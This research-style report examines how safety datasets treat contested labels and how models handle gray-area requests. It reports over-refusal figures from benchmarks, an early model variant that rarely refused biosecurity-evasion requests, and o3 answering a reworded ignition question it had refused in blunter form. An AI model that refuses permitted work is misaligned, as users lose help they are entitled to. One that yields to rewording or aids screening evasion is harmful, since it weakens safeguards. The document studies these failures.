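Researchers who build datasets of requests and responses usually check that each response matches its label. Rao and colleagues instructed LLMs to either comply with or refuse prompts, then used GPT-4 to label the responses and moved any that didn't match their intended label to a different category. A stricter pipeline would delete the mismatches. This would disproportionately remove partial answers, such as an explanation of how locks work that ends by recommending a locksmith, because they are neither plain refusals nor full answers. Rao and colleagues added 1,167 refusals and 1,167 compliant responses of kinds that had confused an earlier classifier, many of them answers with warnings.

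In a sample of 500 items, GPT-4's labels matched the human majority vote 95% of the time for refusals and 92% for harmful prompts, but only 82% for harmful responses. A developer who kept only the items with matching labels for harmful responses would lose 18% of the sample. The annotators each had to agree with the researchers on at least 80% of a screening task, a requirement that can also exclude careful workers who judge borderline cases differently.

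Rewriting can remove borderline requests without deleting anything. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) set out to produce harmless prompts that safety-trained models tend to refuse. One model rewrites a prompt until a safety model flags it but a judge model still labels it harmless. If the judge labels the prompt harmful, the first model revises it. The safety model can label a prompt "controversial", but the pipeline treats that the same as "unsafe", and the judge can only label a prompt as really harmful or as harmful in appearance only.

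Li and colleagues argue that safety training should show models where the boundary between harmless and harmful requests lies, which is a good reason to collect borderline prompts. But their loop keeps only prompts that a single judge considers harmless. A professional reviewer checked a sample of 200 prompts and found that 91% were harmless and likely to provoke a refusal. Because only one person reviewed the sample, the check can't show which prompts people would have disagreed about.

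### How often evaluators disagree about safety

Oesterling and colleagues had five LLMs label responses in the drugs, weapons and banned substances category of BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Each pair of LLMs disagreed on 10–20% of the responses. At those rates, three judges would split on 15–30% of the responses, and a unanimity rule would discard those responses. They estimate that new human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels across the whole dataset. The estimate is rough because they measured disagreement between LLMs, not humans, and only in this category, where dual-use questions are probably more common than elsewhere.

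Human annotators disagree at least as much. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) measured agreement across several languages and countries, and *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (2024) measured it between two medical professionals. The table compares their chance-corrected scores (1 is perfect agreement) with WildGuard's.

| Question | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
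| Is the prompt harmful? | Rao and colleagues | 0.55 |
| Is the response harmful? | Rao and colleagues | 0.50 |
| Is the response a refusal? | Rao and colleagues | 0.72 |
| Is the content hateful, offensive or neutral? | *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* | 0.50 |
| Which of five categories does the suicide content belong to? | *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* | 0.77 |

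If "unsure" answers were rare, these scores mean that WildGuard's three annotators split on about a third of the prompts and a fifth of the responses. Responses have the lower score despite fewer splits because only 17% of them were harmful, so annotators would often agree by chance. The annotators found it easier to recognise a refusal than to decide whether something was harmful.

The medical professionals' higher score came after a second round of labelling. After each round, the researchers used the annotators' comments on uncertain cases to revise the written instructions. A developer who deletes the uncertain cases at the start loses the best evidence of what the instructions leave out.

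The DICES dataset shows the causes in more detail. One part contains 350 conversations between people and a chatbot, each rated by the same 123 people. Oesterling and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's ratings and compared it with a model fitted to safety experts' labels. Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered those responses safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them.

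Ratings also differed between demographic groups. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Raters with a college education objected to a suggestion to drink tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice, but those with less education did not. *DICES Dataset* (2023) does not separate sincere disagreement from rater error and leaves that to future work.

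### What datasets do with the disagreement

Four datasets illustrate the main approaches. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, which contains more than 130,000 examples of everyday moral judgment. WildGuard's test set covers harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) gave annotators an intermediate label, "Needs Caution". *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) collected real cybersecurity questions to test how models respond.

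| Dataset | Agreement required | Treatment of unclear cases | Number removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 4 of 5, 3 of 3, a majority of 7, or 95% of at least 100 votes, depending on the task | Mostly excluded; about 1,000 kept separately without labels | Not reported |
| WildGuard test set | 2 of 3 | Excluded if no two annotators agree | Not reported |
| Aegis | At least three annotations per example; no minimum agreement stated | Labelled "Needs Caution" | No removal for disagreement described |
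| Cybersecurity questions | 3 of 3, after discussion | 50 form a separate ambiguous class; unresolved cases excluded | 150 of 300 candidates, for all reasons |

ETHICS excludes ambiguity on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test whether models can predict widely shared judgments, and scenarios with disputed labels would make poor test questions. They avoided divisive topics such as capital punishment and discarded scenarios with low agreement. For longer scenarios, they used Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. A post counted as clear if at least 95% of the votes agreed and as contentious if the votes split between 40% and 60%. The dataset therefore omits posts that fall between these groups, such as those on which 80% of voters agreed.

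Annotators in India later matched 93.9% of the labels on the short scenarios. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. The figure is weak evidence about contested moral questions in either country, because the filter had already removed most of them.

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) started with 1,142 generated moral scenarios, each meant to have a clearly better choice, and kept 687 after removing duplicates, incoherent scenarios and those that annotators found ambiguous. The paper doesn't give a count for each reason, so the share lost to ambiguity could be anything up to 40%. The researchers also wrote and generated a separate set of 680 ambiguous scenarios. *MoralReason* (2025) later used only that set, because it needed training scenarios without an obvious answer.

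WildGuard has a looser rule, which requires only two of three annotators to agree. On a yes-or-no question, two always agree unless someone answers "unsure", so few items should fail, and most contested items stay in the test set with a majority label. The number removed can't be worked out from the totals, because three labels for each of the original 1,725 pairs would make 5,175, but the finished test set has 5,299.

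Aegis preserves more information by including an intermediate label, "Needs Caution", which applies to 148 of the 1,199 examples (12%) in its test set. Ghosh and colleagues trained one version of a classifier with "Needs Caution" examples counted as unsafe and another with them counted as safe. The first had a better F1 on their own test (0.85 against 0.76), but the second did better on two outside tests. Because they had kept the intermediate label, they could compare the two policies without collecting new annotations.

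That advantage can disappear when someone reuses or extends the data. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) still offered annotators the "Needs Caution" label but reduced the human votes to a safe-or-unsafe majority for training. In conversations that people had marked unsafe, they labeled the responses by majority vote of three LLMs, chosen partly because their labels matched WildGuard's. The way close calls are labeled in one dataset can therefore influence the labels in the next. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) reused the prompts from Aegis2.0 and counted every tied vote as unsafe.

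Other developers resolve disagreements in the opposite direction. *LionGuard* (2024) labels a text unsafe only if three LLMs all classify it as unsafe, because this rule was more accurate than a majority vote in its tests. A text that only two of them classify as unsafe stays in the dataset but isn't labeled unsafe. A borderline request that survives in several datasets may therefore carry different labels simply because the datasets resolve disagreements differently.

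*Bielik Guard* (2026), a set of safety classifiers for Polish, avoids the problem in training by using soft labels, but its evaluation reintroduces it. A text belongs to a category if at least 60% of annotators chose that category, but the model's prediction counts as positive from 50%. If 55% of annotators chose a category and the model predicts exactly 55%, the prediction counts as a false positive.

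The cybersecurity questions show that experts can agree a request is ambiguous. Three experts independently reviewed 300 candidate questions, then discussed their disagreements. The 50 questions in the ambiguous class involve dual-use capabilities or leave out details such as whether the user is authorized. A unanimity rule usually removes such cases, but here the experts were voting on whether a question was ambiguous, so their agreement kept the ambiguous questions in the dataset.

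The rule still removed some disagreement, because the experts also had to agree on how far a model could safely go with each question: a full answer, a limited one or a refusal. Yang and colleagues left out questions on which the experts couldn't agree and don't report how many there were. Other questions may have been excluded for different reasons, since the experts also checked that each one was self-contained and useful for the study. The final set therefore covers uncertainty about the user's purpose and permission much better than it covers disagreement between experts about what a model should do.

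## How models handle gray-area requests, and what training data has to do with it

If borderline requests drop out of a safety dataset, a model trained on it must generalize from the clear cases that remain. The gray-area hypothesis is that the model will often handle borderline requests badly as a result. It may switch too abruptly between answering and refusing, or rely on surface cues, such as an alarming word, that happen to separate the clear cases. It may also never learn to give partial help or ask what the user needs, because clear cases rarely call for either.

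Suppose experts could rate the risk of every request from 0 to 10, and the right policy is to refuse everything above 5. A filter leaves only requests below 3, labelled "answer", and requests above 7, labelled "refuse". A model that starts refusing at 3 and one that starts refusing at 7 both fit this dataset perfectly, but the first wrongly refuses everything between 3 and 5, and the second wrongly answers everything between 5 and 7.

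Real models learn a great deal about harm before safety training begins, and some also learn to reason about a written policy, so they might handle borderline requests sensibly even without contested examples in their safety training. If losing those examples does make models worse, a model trained on a mixture of clear and contested requests should handle borderline requests better than the same model trained on the same total number of requests, all of them clear. Otherwise, the two should perform equally well.

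Poor behaviour on borderline requests is not enough to confirm the hypothesis, because it has at least three other possible causes. Each one predicts that a different change would help:

| Possible cause | Change that should help |
|---|---|
| The training data lacks borderline requests | Add them, and keep the permitted responses the same |
| Training allows only full answers and refusals | Reward partial answers, and keep the requests the same |
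| Separate safeguards block the request | Adjust the safeguards, and keep the model the same |
| The developer wants a refusal | Change the policy |

### What current models do

Over-refusal means declining a request that should have been answered. The best-known test, XSTest, includes 250 safe prompts with wording that resembles harmful ones, and OR-Bench extends the idea with automatically generated prompts. Current models score well on such tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classic over-refusal tests as close to saturated, meaning they can barely distinguish one good model from another. In a July 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's over-refusal rate was among the lowest of any recent model.

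Newer tests are harder. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, generated fresh questions that sound risky but are safe, along with fresh harmful prompts, and kept the ones that best separated models. Here are six of the 14 models in their main results, several of which newer versions have since replaced:

| Model | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Safe questions answered |
|---|---|---|
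| GPT-120B | 99.4% | 87.3% |
| Claude-3.5 | 99.3% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 83.9% |
| Claude-4.5 | 93.2% | 96.8% |
| Grok 4 | 68.6% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 3 | 55.5% | 100.0% |

The three models that were safest on harmful prompts were also the three that answered the fewest safe questions. Across all 14 models, the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.8. Deniz and colleagues infer that models do not consistently distinguish harmful intent from harmless requests that sound similar. The pattern fits the gray-area hypothesis, but it would also appear if all the models could tell the two apart equally well and their developers had chosen different levels of caution. Claude-4.5's scores show that a model can do fairly well on both harmful prompts and safe questions.

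SSP-Bench provides little evidence about contested requests, however. When human annotators checked 200 of the over-refusal questions, agreement was 99%, so a unanimity rule would keep these questions.

*RefusalBench* (2026) tests gray-area requests more directly by grading biology research prompts as benign, borderline or dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes). Models refused 33.6% of the borderline prompts, and refusals generally rose with the level of risk. But GPT-5.5 refused a larger share of benign prompts (57.9%) than borderline ones (51.9%), and Mistral Large 3 refused less than 1% at every level. Three models refused more than half of the prompts that the researchers had written as legitimate requests.

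In the same benchmark, 15.8% of all responses were partial answers, which suggests that models do have responses between full compliance and refusal. Newer models also vary the wording of their refusals more than GPT-4o did, and they usually explain why they are refusing. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical.

### Refusals that come from outside the model

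Some apparent refusals have nothing to do with the model's training data. Developers often place classifiers around a model to block risky requests before it can respond. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent evaluators tested Claude Fable 5, flagged prompts never reached the model. The API that most evaluators used returned a refusal instead. A benchmark that counts such refusals measures the classifier and the model together.

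The classifiers can make a large difference to how gray-area requests are handled. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that cut the number of biology queries diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so training data can't explain why one blocks a request that the other answers.

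Written instructions also affect how models handle sensitive requests. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 without its production classifiers and reported in the system card that it rarely refused benign requests about sensitive topics. On clearly harmful requests, 94.67% of its responses were harmless when it had no system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). Adding the system prompt from the claude.ai website raised that to 99.53% without any retraining.

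Many of the harmful responses were partial answers. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give practical details about something closely related, especially on illegal drugs. In one case, it declined to name an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic notes that its grading was deliberately conservative and that many of these responses discouraged drug use. Reasonable people disagree about advice like this, so when a model gives partial help, evaluators can still disagree, but about the response instead of the request.

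### Adding examples near the boundary

The experiments most relevant to the hypothesis change the training examples near the line between answering and refusing. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other political questions.

López-Ávila and colleagues had Qwen write its own training data. They gave it harmful prompts with an instruction to refuse, and used a separate classifier to check that each response was a refusal. On the first attempt, 8,009 prompts (19.88%) produced no acceptable refusal. A simple pipeline would drop these prompts, which they suspect include the hardest ones. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the number to 79.

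Training on the resulting refusals made Qwen refuse far more harmful requests, but also far more harmless ones. Its refusal rate on harmful political prompts rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, and its rate of unsafe responses on three general safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. Its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. The training data in this run contained only harmful prompts, so the model had no examples of when not to refuse.

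Adding harmless prompts helps, even if they aren't borderline. Another version included about 5,000 harmless prompts from an existing dataset. Over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2% when the answers came from an outside source and 5.2% when Qwen wrote them itself. The prompts were almost identical, so the gap came mostly from the source of the answers and the checks on them.

The researchers then added examples from closer to the boundary. A generator turned each harmful prompt into a pair, with a harmful paraphrase and a harmless request on the same topic. A request for a misleading message to frighten older voters, for instance, might become a question about how parties campaign among older voters. The generator produced a mixture of clear, borderline and mixed cases. The main comparison added 4,986 of the harmless requests to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs:

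| Refusals | Without the harmless counterparts | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless side of each pair | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Harmful side of each pair | 91.88% | 87.72% |

The model wrongly refused about 443 fewer harmless requests and failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones. Whether avoiding about seven wrongful refusals justifies one more failure to refuse depends on how dangerous the harmful requests are. Many people would accept that trade for political persuasion, but few would for biological weapons.

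This is good evidence that examples near the boundary can change a model's behaviour there. It is weaker evidence about contested examples, because each request in a pair had one intended treatment, and the study gives no separate results for clear, borderline and mixed cases. The researchers also didn't compare the 4,986 harmless counterparts with an equal number of harmless prompts from elsewhere, so some of the improvement may have come from just having more harmless examples. The test pairs came from the same generator as the training pairs, so the improvement would be smaller on requests that people wrote.

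The training method kept Qwen's responses to harmless prompts close to those of the original model, which had refused only 2% of XSTest's safe prompts. This suggests a more modest interpretation, in which the added examples mostly stopped safety training from spoiling judgments Qwen could already make and didn't have to teach it anything new about the gray area.

López-Ávila and colleagues also tried 11,955 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. FalseReject, a 2025 dataset, has a similar purpose. Their prompts sharply reduced over-refusal, but the paper is inconsistent about safety. Unsafe responses became rarer according to the main text and more common according to a figure caption. Special data near the boundary is not always necessary. ThinkSafe, the earlier method they built on, reached 1.2% over-refusal on XSTest by training on general safety prompts, with unsafe responses averaging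 5.6% on the same three tests.

### Rewarding partial answers

OpenAI's work on safe-completions supports a different explanation, that the main fault is making a model choose between full compliance and refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) begins with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the prompt that reads like an engineering problem, but gave a one-sentence refusal to the other, which begins "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance."

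OpenAI had trained o3 with deliberative alignment, so it could reason about the policy. In the published part of its reasoning, o3 treated the engineering version as a circuit-design task and considered the weapons policy only for the blunter version. The gray-area hypothesis predicts this kind of reliance on surface cues, but the evidence here is one pair of prompts, which the researchers chose to illustrate the problem.

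The new method changes both stages of safety training. In the first stage, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, one reward model scores how well each response complies with the policy, $s$, and another scores how helpful it is, $h$. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

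$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked or by helping in another way, such as pointing to a safer alternative. These invented scores show how the reward treats different responses to one dual-use question:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General answer with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
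| General answer within the policy | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with a reason and alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Refusal only | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A careful general answer earns the most reward here. Refusal training gives such an answer no separate credit, because it rewards the model based on whether it was right to refuse.

Multiplying the scores has a drawback when the safety score is contested. Suppose a more detailed answer has a helpfulness score of 0.9, and the safety model has a 20% chance of scoring it 0 and an 80% chance of scoring it 1. Its expected reward is 0.72, which is higher than the safer answer's 0.60. The formula would favour the more detailed answer until the chance of a severe violation reached one in three.

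OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour to focus on whether a response would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the prompt was a request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. For example, a model can now describe common car-theft methods in general terms. If a user states an intention to cause harm, the model must still refuse, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

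To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions. Both versions had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same later training data. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained with safe-completions. That comparison is more realistic but less informative, because the two models differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each.

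In the controlled comparison, safe-completions made responses to dual-use prompts safer and slightly more helpful. Safety on benign and malicious prompts stayed about the same overall, although it fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones.

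The helpfulness scores need careful interpretation. The scale gives a plain refusal 1 point and a response with safety advice at least 2, so a model trained to add advice will score higher almost by definition. The researchers also scored helpfulness only for safe responses. When the refusal-trained model fully answered a dual-use question, its response often counted as unsafe and was excluded, so plain refusals made up a larger share of its average.

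A separate human evaluation avoids both problems. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote which response.

| Comparison | Responses rated safe | More helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, controlled | 87% | 30% |
| Safe-completions, controlled | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

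(The remaining comparisons for helpfulness were ties.)

On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two controlled models were about equally safe, but the one trained with safe-completions scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. Unsafe responses from models trained this way also tended to be less dangerous. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses, 14.7% were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

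The controlled comparison supports the two-way-choice explanation because gray-area behaviour improved without a deliberate increase in borderline training examples. It can't show which part of the method was responsible, since the types of example responses and the reward both changed. Yuan and colleagues say the two models received the same amount of safety training, but the prompts may have differed.

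Both explanations could be right. A reward for partial answers can teach a model to give them only if the training data includes prompts where a partial answer is best. If an agreement filter has already removed every dual-use prompt, full answers and refusals will earn the highest rewards on almost all the remaining prompts.

OpenAI still uses the approach, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on safe completions for AI agents and for users under 18. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) also changes the reward, by combining a helpfulness score with an LLM judge's verdict on whether the model refused a harmless prompt. The paper includes a five-step scale for grading refusals, which runs from a direct answer, through partial help, to a response that lectures the user or ends the conversation. Such a scale can reveal changes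 in partial help that a yes-or-no measure would miss.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies removed only the safety examples that split evaluators and then measured how the model handled borderline requests. The boundary-pair experiment comes closest because it changed the training data near the boundary and measured the effect on both sides. But it added examples instead of removing them, and people had not voted on them. The controlled test of safe-completions used more realistic prompts and included human reviewers, so its results are more convincing, but they mainly concern the choice of responses. SSP-Bench and RefusalBench are weaker evidence about causes because they compare finished models whose data, rewards, policies and safeguards all differ.

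A direct test would train four versions of one model, varying whether the training data includes contested requests and whether the reward is two-way or graded. If contested requests helped only under the graded reward, the result would show that both the examples and the choice of responses matter.

### When a firm refusal is intended

A developer may want a model to refuse a whole class of requests even though most requesters are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from someone who would use the answer to cause harm a million times greater than the benefit of one legitimate answer. The expected harm per request is then 100 times the benefit, so refusing everyone is the better policy. On such topics, evaluators may disagree about an individual request and still agree that the model should refuse it.

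Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1 allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but block the same search in compiled programs, because attackers more often work without the source code. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for searching compiled programs. In the safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes training the model so that it can refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, which means the same dual-use question can get different responses by design.

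Models can also refuse too little. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model that, when tested without its external biology classifiers, rarely refused requests related to evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test. A benchmark that rewarded partial help on those requests would have given the corrected variant a lower score.

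Even when a developer draws a line intentionally, the model should apply it consistently. A refusal should hold when a user rewords the request, but o3's refusal on the fireworks question did not. A strict policy on biology also doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 refused benign prompts more often than borderline ones. Developers can check for both problems by testing reworded versions of each forbidden request alongside similar requests that the policy allows.

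## Choosing what to do with contested examples, and testing the choice

Deleting a contested example is the easiest way to deal with it. A developer can also have an expert settle the label, write a rule that settles it, train on the evaluators' votes, or accept more than one answer. The right choice depends mostly on why the evaluators disagreed, and a fairly small experiment can show whether the choice matters for a particular model.

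### Deleting the example or settling its label

Deletion suits examples that nobody can repair, such as a garbled prompt with two nonsensical responses. It is also reasonable when data is plentiful and the model will rarely encounter contested cases. It is a poor choice when the rejected examples cluster in one category, as they seemed to among the compliant passages in the accounting data, because deleting them leaves too few examples of that category in the training data.

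A milder option is to delete only the label. *Fuzzy Overclustering* (2021), which classifies plankton images, uses labels only for images that people could identify with certainty. It keeps the uncertain images as unlabelled data, because training on their labels made the results worse. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to discard a contested response but keep the prompt for a later training stage that needs no reference answer.

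If a question has a right answer that most evaluators missed, someone with more knowledge or time can supply it. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) compared crowdworkers' majority labels with adjudicated labels, for which someone usually resolves the differences between at least two annotators by hand. Adjudicated labels raised a model's accuracy from 80.2% to 97.2% on photographs of outdoor scenes and from 75.2% to 84.9% on relations between medical terms, but by less than one point on two other tasks.

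The test labels were also adjudicated, which favours models trained on adjudicated labels. Two annotators labelled one photograph "tall building" and a third chose "inside city", which was also the adjudicated label. Both descriptions are fair, so expert review can make one person's convention look like a fact. It is also slow and expensive.

When evaluators lacked information, the developer can supply it, for instance by showing them the rest of the conversation. Synthetic examples have no real user behind them, so the developer has to invent the missing facts. A request to get into a laptop can become two clear requests, one from its owner and one from a thief. The original is also worth keeping, with a clarifying question as the target response, because real users will still send requests without that context.

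A written rule works when the instructions were vague and the developer is entitled to decide what they mean. It takes some thought and a round of relabelling, but it can help a lot, as it did when clearer definitions more than doubled agreement among the political science students. Some cases, though, stay contested however many rules are written. Uma and colleagues describe research on parts of speech in which increasingly detailed guidelines failed to eliminate the hard cases. Annotators disagree, for example, about whether "stone" in "stone lion" is a noun or an adjective, and a rule that mandates one reading doesn't make it more correct.

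### Three ways to train on the votes

If the disagreement is real, the developer can keep it in the training data by using soft labels. The developer can also keep each evaluator's verdict as a separate training item, so an example with seven "toxic" votes and three "fine" votes appears ten times. The total loss over those ten items is ten times the soft-label loss, so the same predictions minimize both.

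If the verdicts are kept separate and each carries an anonymous evaluator number, the developer can also recompute the labels later under a different policy or study how groups of evaluators differ. Keeping them separate takes more storage and computing time, and it can expose the opinions of individual evaluators.

The third method trains on majority labels but gives contested examples less weight. Uma and colleagues tested a version that sets each example's weight to the share of evaluator pairs that agree. In a vote of two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the example gets a third of the weight of a unanimous one. This limits the damage from a wrong label. But the target is still the majority label, so weighting doesn't teach the model that people disagree.

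Suppose again that 70% of evaluators would call a certain kind of comment toxic, and three of them vote independently on each comment. A model that fits the training data perfectly learns a different confidence under each treatment:

| Treatment of the three votes | Learned confidence in "toxic" |
|---|---|
| Keep unanimous examples only | 93% |
| Majority label, weighted by agreement | 84% |
| Majority label, equal weights | 78% |
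| Soft labels, or every vote as a separate item | 70% |

Weighting therefore makes overconfidence worse than plain majority voting does, because it is a partial version of the unanimity rule.

### How well soft labels work

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, 2019) collected the human labels in CIFAR-10H and trained eight kinds of image network on either soft labels or ordinary single labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other images from the original collection. On the least familiar images, where a zebra counted as a horse and an ibex as a deer, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Soft labels also made the networks much less confident when they were wrong, but only slightly less confident when they were right.

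Uma and colleagues made a broader comparison on six datasets. The tasks were tagging parts of speech in tweets, deciding whether a phrase refers to something already mentioned, finding medical relations, judging whether one sentence implies another, and classifying two sets of images. The table shows accuracy against adjudicated or other reference labels.

| Training labels | Parts of speech | Earlier mentions | Medical relations | Implication | Outdoor scenes | CIFAR-10H |
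|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 78.1% | 90.7% | 75.2% | 60.7% | 80.2% | 65.3% |
| Majority, low-agreement items removed | 72.2% | 68.5% | 74.9% | 54.8% | 86.1% | 64.0% |
| Majority, weighted by agreement | 78.2% | 90.4% | 75.3% | 61.0% | 85.5% | 66.0% |
| Soft labels | 79.8% | 92.9% | 75.6% | 60.9% | 84.7% | 66.5% |
| Every vote as a separate item | 79.2% | 92.1% | 75.7% | 60.0% | 83.5% | 68.5% |

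Filtering lowered accuracy on five of the six datasets. The exception was the outdoor scenes, which had only 2.5 votes per image from annotators who often contradicted the reference label. Uma and colleagues suggest that the model lost little there because it started from features learned on other images. The filter was strict, removing every item whose agreement was below its dataset's average. Uma and colleagues did not compare it with removing the same number of items at random, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from having less data.

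Uma and colleagues found that soft labels beat majority labels on every dataset, but often by less than a point. They chose the best of several ways to turn votes into soft labels for each dataset, which favors soft labels a little. On the three yes-or-no tasks, soft labels had no real accuracy advantage over the best methods of combining votes into one label. When they instead compared the models' probabilities with the annotators' votes, soft labels beat majority labels on all six datasets. They conclude that the best method depends on both the dataset and the form of evaluation. Training on votes alone worked best when there were many judgments from good annotators. With fewer or poorer judgments, combining the votes with adjudicated labels usually worked better.

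Newer results mostly agree. Kang and Mussmann cite an extensive 2025 study in which soft labels and separate votes both outperformed more complex methods. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2026), Singh, Tiwari and colleagues trained small classifiers on top of existing language and image models. Soft labels raised accuracy on ChaosNLI from 51.8% to 55.3%, but accuracy hardly changed on politeness ratings and difficult CIFAR-10H images. On all three datasets, predictions moved closer to the annotators' votes, as measured by KL divergence. The paper reports an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but the reductions calculated from its own results are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%.

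A gain from soft labels can really be a gain from better labels, because collecting several votes also corrects mistakes. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects. They had 480 people label images of handwritten digits, about six per image. One set of images was synthetic and deliberately ambiguous, with labels from a model, and the human majority disagreed with about a third of those labels. The researchers trained networks on the model's labels, then on the new majority labels, then on soft labels. For the strongest of their three networks, accuracy on the synthetic images rose as follows:

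| Test images | Gain from new majority labels | Further gain from soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 14.8 points | 4.0 points |
| Contested | 4.4 points | 4.4 points |

Compared with majority labels, soft labels also cut the distance to the human votes from 0.905 to 0.479 on contested images, but only from 0.266 to 0.262 on unanimous ones. A single average over the whole test set would have hidden this difference.

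Soft labels can also fail. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, trained classifiers to recognise 28 emotions in Reddit comments, with three to five annotators per comment. For the three standard methods they tested, soft labels made calibration to the majority label slightly worse and moved predictions slightly further from the annotators' votes. A few votes spread over 28 emotions give only a very rough estimate of how opinion is distributed. The measure of distance from the votes also differed from the training loss, so reducing the loss need not reduce the distance.

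Cost also matters, because three votes on each of 1,000 examples cost as much as one vote on each of 3,000. In *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022) conclude from theory, simulations and experiments with images that single labels are good enough when examples are plentiful, but that soft labels are more useful when examples are scarce or the test data is unfamiliar.

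If each example has only one label and nobody can collect more, the training method can allow for ambiguity. *Learning from Ambiguous Data with Hard Labels* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class and treats the classes the annotator didn't choose as unlabelled instead of wrong, so an image labelled "dog" can still be partly a wolf. When trained on four sets of artificially blended images, this method averaged 61.6% accuracy, compared with 48.8% for ordinary training. The test images were ordinary, so the result doesn't show how the method handles ambiguous cases.

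### Several valid answers, or a separate class

When an example has two readings, the dataset can store an answer for each. *FALCON* (Lee, Rumsey and colleagues, 2026) does this with synthetic questions about databases, paired with queries in the database language SQL. In a question about a shop, for example, "best customers" might mean those who spent the most or those who ordered most often, and each meaning needs a different query.

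In their pipeline, a language model writes a query and then a question that the query answers. A small classifier scores how ambiguous the question is. The pipeline discards extremely ambiguous questions. For moderately ambiguous ones, the language model tries up to three times to write a second valid query. If all three attempts fail, the question stays in the dataset with only its original query.

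Human annotators checked 100 finished examples. Of the 93 that needed no second query, the pipeline correctly left 92 alone, a specificity of 98.9%. It found and correctly handled two of the seven that did need one, a recall of 28.6%. With only seven cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 71%.

Lee and colleagues deliberately made the pipeline cautious, arguing that a false alarm adds a bad query while a miss only leaves out an optional extra. But a miss also trains the model to treat an ambiguous question as having one right answer, and the check found about five misses for every two successes. Storing alternatives prevents this only for the cases the pipeline detects.

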